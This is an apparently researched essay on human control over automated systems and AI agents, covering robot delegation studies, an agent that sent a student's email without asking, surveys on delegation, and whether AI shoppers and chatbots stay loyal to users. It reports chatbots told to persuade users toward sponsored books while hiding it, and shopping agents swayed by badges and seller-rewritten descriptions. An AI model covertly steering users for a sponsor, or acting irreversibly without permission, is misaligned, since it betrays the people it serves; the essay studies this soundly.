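Bainbridge had already reported a preliminary study in which process operators whose process was highly controllable had less stress and a stronger feeling of achievement, whether they controlled it by hand or through adequate automation. This was only a correlation, but it hints that independence in a machine need not feel bad. It also fits the idea that people care about being able to get the process to do what they want, and not just about doing it by hand.

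### Who is in charge of the robot

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, separated two things that earlier studies had tended to run together: whether a robot acts by itself and whether somebody other than the user is in charge of it. They described four household robots to 21 people. The user steered one by remote control, and a professional operator steered another. The user taught the third by demonstration, after which it worked by itself. The fourth also worked by itself, but followed the manufacturer's program. Participants answered six questions about each robot, on matters such as control, predictability and responsibility, and the average gave a score from 1 to 5. The statistical model predicts these scores:

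| | The user is in charge | Someone else is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| A person steers the robot | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| The robot works by itself | 2.5 | 1.5 |

People felt most in control when they steered the robot themselves. They felt considerably more in control of a robot they had taught than of one that a stranger steered, even though the taught robot moved on its own. When a stranger was in charge, whether the robot worked by itself made almost no difference to how in control people felt. Participants who said they trusted the stranger rated their control about 1.25 points higher. Some participants also said that having decided to buy the robot made them feel more in control of it.

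This suggests that delegation itself accounts for only part of the lost feeling of control, and that delegating on someone else's terms accounts for more. But the two robots differed in more than who had taught them. Yang and colleagues told participants that they could take over the robot they had taught if they were dissatisfied with it, and that the manufacturer's robot might start tasks nobody had asked for. The higher score may therefore reflect the option to take over, or the absence of unrequested tasks, as well as the teaching.

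Preferences also changed with the risk. For watering plants and fetching the mail, people mostly wanted a robot that worked by itself. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer's program last. "I only trust myself here," one participant wrote. But participants never used any of the robots. Steering a robot arm through a kitchen by remote control is slow and difficult, and a parent who did it might make more mistakes than the program. The 21 participants, 18 of them women, were all aged between 18 and 34, so their answers may not represent older or disabled people.

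### When an agent sends the email

For *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates used a real agent, OpenClaw, for five tasks. It looked up a payment deadline, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned two days of work and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated it on several scales from 1 to 5.

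Students wanted the agent to ask before acting more for the email than for any other task, rating this wish at 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the others. They also trusted the agent least with the email, at 3.10 compared with 3.80 or more for the other tasks. All 20 complained that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted to see a preview. The study calls this "delegation regret", meaning that people accept the quality of the work but wish the agent had asked permission first.

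Importance alone does not explain the difference, because submitting the wrong assignment could harm a student more than sending a clumsy email. The agent only recommended which version to submit and left the student to submit it, whereas the email reached another person and nobody could take it back. One student had told the agent to send the email as soon as it was written and still thought the agent should have stopped for a review.

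The email's quality may have mattered more than the term "delegation regret" suggests. Students rated its success at 3.70, while the other four tasks scored 4.30 or more, so some may have wanted a preview partly because the email could have been better. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, and the results are partly a reaction to one product, since this version of OpenClaw sent emails without a preview. The emails went to a test account, so students might have been even more uneasy about emailing a real professor.

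### What people say they would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked many more people about many more tasks, but the tasks were all imaginary. Each of 289 American adults considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), the average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Across all areas, 15 per cent of answers were for complete delegation, 16 per cent were for none, and the rest were in between.

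Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. People who trusted it one point more, on a five-point scale, wanted nearly half a point more delegation. Those who worried that delegation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Worries about privacy made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for people's other answers. People trusted an AI agent less (3.02 out of 5) than a human worker (3.41) or a team of a person and an AI (3.43).

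The study concludes from people's written comments that they often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming one. Yet people explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule what the AI did in only 8.8 per cent of the comments. They asked for help or guidance in 66.2 per cent and for the AI to carry out the task itself in 48.0 per cent, and many comments included both requests. Some people may have taken the final say for granted, and others may not have thought about it because they were only imagining the task and nothing had gone wrong.

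The contrast with the students suggests that people are willing to delegate more when they only imagine an AI doing a task than when they have watched it happen. In the survey, communication was the area where the largest share of answers, 25.3 per cent, favoured handing over the entire task. Nearly all the students, who had just watched an agent send an email in their name, wanted it to ask first. The two studies asked different people different questions, so they don't prove that experience changes minds. But asking people to suppose that an AI could do the whole task encourages them to suppose that it would do it well. The survey also recruited only people who had already used AI, and 62 per cent of them had a positive attitude towards it, so the general public might want to hand over less.

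The newer studies support Barkhuus and Dey's finding that people are willing to give up some control for something useful. People are more willing when the task is low in risk, and the students also minded much less when they could still decide what to do with the result. The robot study also found that people feel more in control of a machine that follows their own instructions than of one that follows somebody else's.

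### Why felt and actual control come apart

People judge how much control they have by what they can notice, such as whether they pressed the button, whether the machine asked them, and whether anything surprising happened. Their actual control depends on what would have happened if they had wanted something else or the machine had made a mistake, which they rarely learn. A user who approves forty harmless commands cannot tell from that experience whether she would have stopped a dangerous one.

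People can feel in control without having much control. The students strongly agreed that they preferred to approve important actions (4.60 out of 5), but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when an agent asked them. Nobody asked the testers how they felt, but the agent waited for their decision, which is what the students said they wanted. Adding more approval requests might therefore increase people's feeling of control much more than their actual control. A preview of the whole email may be better because it shows people something they can judge.

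People can also feel less in control than they are. The student who told the agent to send the email as soon as it was written was uneasy even though the agent did what the student had asked. The people who directed robots by brain signals felt least in control when they chose every step themselves.

Feeling little control can still be a reasonable response to a real risk. An email that turns out well doesn't show that the student could have prevented a bad one, and that may be what troubled the student. The feeling also matters in itself, because people have to live with these machines. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Running it by hand may have been less efficient, but it gave the operators some practice.

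People can feel more or less in control than they are, so felt and actual control need to be measured separately. The robot and delegation surveys show what people expect to feel and what they prefer, but not whether they could supervise the machines they choose. The records of Claude Code show what users did, but not whether they felt in control or were even watching the screen. The colonoscopy studies measured doctors' performance, but not whether the doctors noticed any change in it. A better test would be to give people an agent for several months, plant a few mistakes in its work, regularly ask how much in control they feel, and compare their answers with the number of mistakes they catch.

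## Whose interests does the machine serve?

Suppose a woman asks two agents to book her a flight, and each books one that costs 40 dollars more than necessary. One agent was serving her but misread a table of fares. The other was serving the airline it chose, which pays the agent's maker a commission.

Misreadings will favour one airline this month and another the next, and the maker has every reason to fix them. But the commission always favours the same airline, and the maker earns more as the agent gets better at talking the shopper into booking with it. Progress in AI should therefore reduce errors, but it won't make machines more loyal to their users. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of AI platforms, points out that a more capable model is better at working out what a shopper needs, which makes it more useful to her and its advertising more valuable.

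### Why Brey expected divided loyalties

Brey thought firms would want to use the authority of smart objects. An advertiser normally has to persuade a customer directly, but once a business had "convinced" an object she already trusts, the object could persuade her instead. The business could arrange this with the designers or later, over the network. The object could persuade her without giving false information, by drawing attention to the needs that a product can meet and leaving out the rest.

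Brey imagined a bathroom mirror, ten years in the future, that tells a man called George he looks tired and has been working too hard. It recommends eight days in Hawaii for 900 dollars, has already checked with his employer's computer whether he can take the time off, and gives him ten minutes to accept. Everything the mirror tells him may be true, but George could also go to bed earlier or ask for shorter hours, neither of which would earn a travel company any money.

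Other parties may want to influence how an object behaves for reasons unrelated to selling. A manufacturer might make it refuse to do anything that could lead to a lawsuit, and an insurer might make it refuse anything too risky. The state might require it to enforce the law. In an office, the employer usually owns the system, so the system is likely to serve the employer's needs rather than those of the staff who use it. In a shared living room, each user is a third party to the others.

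Bohn, Coroama and colleagues (2004), in *Social, Economic, and Ethical Implications of Ambient Intelligence and Ubiquitous Computing*, had already described objects that are no longer completely "loyal" to their owners. Their example is a car that refuses to open its door because the driver has stopped in a no-parking zone. They accept that such a system might be desirable in a crowded city, but think it would need a manual override for emergencies, such as taking an injured person to hospital. Brey describes the override more broadly, as letting users make their own decisions, which would allow any driver to ignore the parking rule. Limiting the override to emergencies preserves the rule, but somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency.

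### Silent commerce and advertising

The consultancy Accenture used the term "silent commerce" for objects that shop for themselves with their owners' authorisation. Its examples included a photocopier that orders its own paper and a Barbie doll that compares new clothes with its wardrobe and buys more with the child's pocket money, "even though the owner might not know it". According to Bohn and colleagues, Accenture's website mentioned only "a doll" after Barbie's manufacturer sent in its lawyers. Unlike the photocopier, which meets a need the office already has, the doll spends a child's money on clothes nobody asked for.

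Software has since begun to handle purchases, though not in this way. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which lets people buy things inside ChatGPT, and a technical standard for purchases through agents. The AI search company Perplexity has a similar service, Instant Buy. Both begin with a person's request, so they resemble the photocopier more than the doll. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites an estimate that about 23 per cent of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. That figure is weak evidence of silent commerce, because "AI-assisted" can include people who only asked for advice.

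Advertising has also reached AI assistants. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites its announcement. Google shows advertisements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to *Monetizing Intelligence*, legislators had begun to examine the practice by October 2026.

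An advertisement next to an answer differs from Brey's mirror, where the advice itself is the advertisement. Researchers have tested how well language models could advertise through their advice, as the mirror does, and how easily sellers can influence an agent that shops by itself.

### What makes an agent choose a product

Allouah and colleagues built an imitation online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked agents based on three models from 2025 to choose a good product for a typical person. Across thousands of trials, they randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges, which allowed them to measure the effect of each. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which every product has a score:

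probability of choosing a product = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) for all eight products

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.06 to a product's score. This multiplies the product's odds by about 2.9, so a 10 per cent chance of being chosen rises to 24 per cent. The table shows the effect of three changes on a product that starts at 10 per cent.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
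|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were less likely to choose products with an advertising label and more likely to choose products the shop recommended. Claude Sonnet 4 was as likely to choose a lamp with the shop's recommendation badge at about 38 dollars as the same lamp without the badge at 20 dollars. It chose a product 4.5 per cent of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. A seller who pays for a better position can therefore gain more from the position than they lose from the "Sponsored" label.

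Sellers could also gain by rewording their product descriptions. The researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing any features. On average, this raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Some of these gains may be harmless, since a clearer description can help a buyer choose well.

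Nobody had paid these agents to favour anyone, so their preference for the top row was an error. But a seller or shop that learns of such an error can exploit it, and the agent then serves that business without its maker intending it to. Fixing the error may not end the problem. An update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so sellers would only have had to find out which row the new version favoured.

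Agents would probably be harder to influence if they had more information than they did in this experiment. The buyer had expressed no preferences, and the agents could not open a page with more details. When the researchers told the agents to prioritise price, the badge mattered much less, although position still had some effect. Newer models may behave differently.

### A chatbot with a sponsor

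Salvi and colleagues studied chatbots that advise people, rather than agents that make purchases. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five language models. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

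| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the chatbot tried to persuade participants, they chose sponsored books about 40 percentage points more often than expected by chance, and the labels did not significantly reduce this effect. When the chatbot hid its aim, it persuaded fewer people, but hardly anyone could tell which books it was promoting. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

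The readers did not clearly end up with worse books. When the researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of their book, a similar share kept the book in all five groups, between 30 and 39 per cent. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so a sponsored book was on average as good as any other. Many readers still lost control over the outcome, because the book they received depended on which books were sponsored and not on what they liked.

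Real sponsors may have more to gain by promoting products that are worse value. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits earlier experiments in which most of 23 language models favoured a more expensive sponsored flight, a choice that benefits the sponsor at the traveller's expense. Salvi and colleagues also instructed their chatbots to persuade, so their results show what a company could do with an assistant, not that any company does it.

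### The thermostats in Colorado

On 30 August 2022, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's house in Arvada, Colorado. It was about 90°F (32°C) outside, and the thermostat was locked at 78 or 79°F (26°C) because of an "energy emergency". Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reported that the utility Xcel Energy had locked about 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for several hours. Some said it was 88°F (31°C) indoors.

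All of them had joined a programme that paid 100 dollars at the start and 25 dollars a year for letting Xcel adjust their thermostats on hot days. They could normally reverse the adjustment. But a power plant unit had failed during the heat that day, and Xcel removed the override for the first time in the programme's six years, according to 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time*. Xcel's website had warned of rare events that "cannot be overridden", as Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan utilities say their customers will control their own thermostats* reported. Talarico told Denver7 he had no idea this could happen.

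Xcel Energy gave regulators its *AC Rewards Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers* in 2019. The terms allowed Xcel to lock thermostats only during a formal alert that the grid could no longer meet expected demand. They also allowed Xcel to remove customers who opted out too often, and to change the terms at any time. Colorado's terms may have been different.

The thermostats worked as Xcel intended, under an arrangement the customers had joined. Xcel had a good argument that the lockout helped everyone, since a blackout would have stopped the air conditioning altogether. It had also paid the participants, who made up only about 1.5 per cent of its 1.5 million customers in Colorado. Together, the people who relied on the grid may have gained control over an outcome they all cared about, while each participant lost control over the temperature at home.

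But customers lost the override when they most wanted it. Bohn and colleagues wanted drivers to have an override for their own emergencies. In Colorado, the utility declared the emergency, and a resident who felt ill from the heat could not override the thermostat setting.

The technology did not require this. Seattle City Light promises in its *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ* that it will never override a customer's decision to opt out. Consumers Energy, in Michigan, told Michigan Capitol Confidential that its customers always keep control, although using it may affect their payments. By August 2026, the enrolment page for Xcel Energy's own programme promised "complete control" and the right to opt out of any event, but customers could not tell from it whether Xcel had abolished mandatory events or just left them out of its advertising.

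### What other people learn

Surveillance can reduce control because what others learn about a person can give them power over that person. Suppose a father would pay up to 60 dollars for a toy that a shop sells for 40. If the shop learns this from the data his household produces, it can charge him 59, which leaves him 19 dollars less for everything else. Bohn and colleagues report that sellers are interested in such individual prices, but that Amazon quickly suspended a trial of them for DVDs after customers complained.

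Refusing to share data can also become expensive. If a car reports how its owner drives, an insurer can charge careful drivers less. Drivers who refuse then pay more, because the insurer has to spread the cost of its uncertainty over fewer and fewer people. Bohn and colleagues expect this to limit the choices of drivers on low incomes in particular. Brey cites a similar argument by the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich, who thought consent came close to blackmail if the only alternative was to stay out of a public building.

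Rouvroy (2008) argues in *Privacy, Data Protection, and the Unprecedented Challenges of Ambient Intelligence* that people who cannot control how others collect, use and disclose information about them are subject to "the unbalanced power of others", whether public authorities or private firms. Rouvroy also warns that people under constant observation have strong reasons to conform in advance. A family that believes its insurer can see inside the refrigerator may stop buying butter, even if the insurer never looks.

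Being known can also give a person more control. A patient usually gains control over her health when her doctor has her full records, because the doctor has a duty to act in her interest and she can complain if he does not. An employer with the same records would have power over her but no such duty. Hernández-Ramírez (2019), in *On False Augmented Agency*, argues that smart products tend to create the second kind of relationship, in which people feel more capable while the firms that collect their data benefit.

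### Whether loyalty can be secured

Defenders of delegation can reply that disloyalty is a business decision, so design, competition or law could prevent it. In one encouraging result for design, *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short instruction from the user, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in all twelve models tested. The paper does not expect educating users to solve the problem for harmful products. Users also have to know that they need the instruction, and a company could build a similar one into its assistant only if it were willing to lose the sponsor's money. On a different problem, Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to ignore a product's position hardly helped.

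People could also get information from somebody who is not selling anything. Bohn and colleagues suggested that a consumer organisation could link a product's electronic label to its own information, such as an allergy warning, instead of the producer's.

Competition could help if customers left disloyal services. *Monetizing Intelligence* considers platforms that offer ad-free paid plans alongside cheaper plans with advertising, so people could pay for an assistant that has no advertisers to please. It also cites an experiment in which people trusted an AI less when it disclosed advertising for a product they had asked about. This gives firms a reason to avoid advertising, but also a reason to make it hard to notice. In the book experiment, only 22 per cent of the people whose chatbot openly pushed sponsored books noticed any promotion, and customers will not leave over something they have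 not noticed. Some customers also have no other provider to switch to. A household in Denver that prefers Seattle's thermostat terms can leave Xcel's programme, but it cannot buy electricity from Seattle City Light.

Law can limit what firms do even when customers do not notice a problem. Rouvroy describes European rules that require firms to process personal data fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another lawful basis. People may see and correct their data, and an independent authority checks that firms comply. These rules address surveillance more directly than biased advice. Brey adds that people often agree to share data knowing very little about how others will use it, so a rule that relies on consent may protect them less than it seems to.

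The book experiment suggests that requiring labels on biased advice would achieve little. Placing sponsored books first in the chatbot's list had no clear effect compared with ordinary search, and most of the effect came from telling the chatbot to persuade. A law might therefore work better if it allowed labelled placement but forbade companies to let sponsors influence what an assistant recommends or how it describes the options. Inspectors would need to see the assistant's instructions and records to enforce this, because users would rarely know that anything was wrong.
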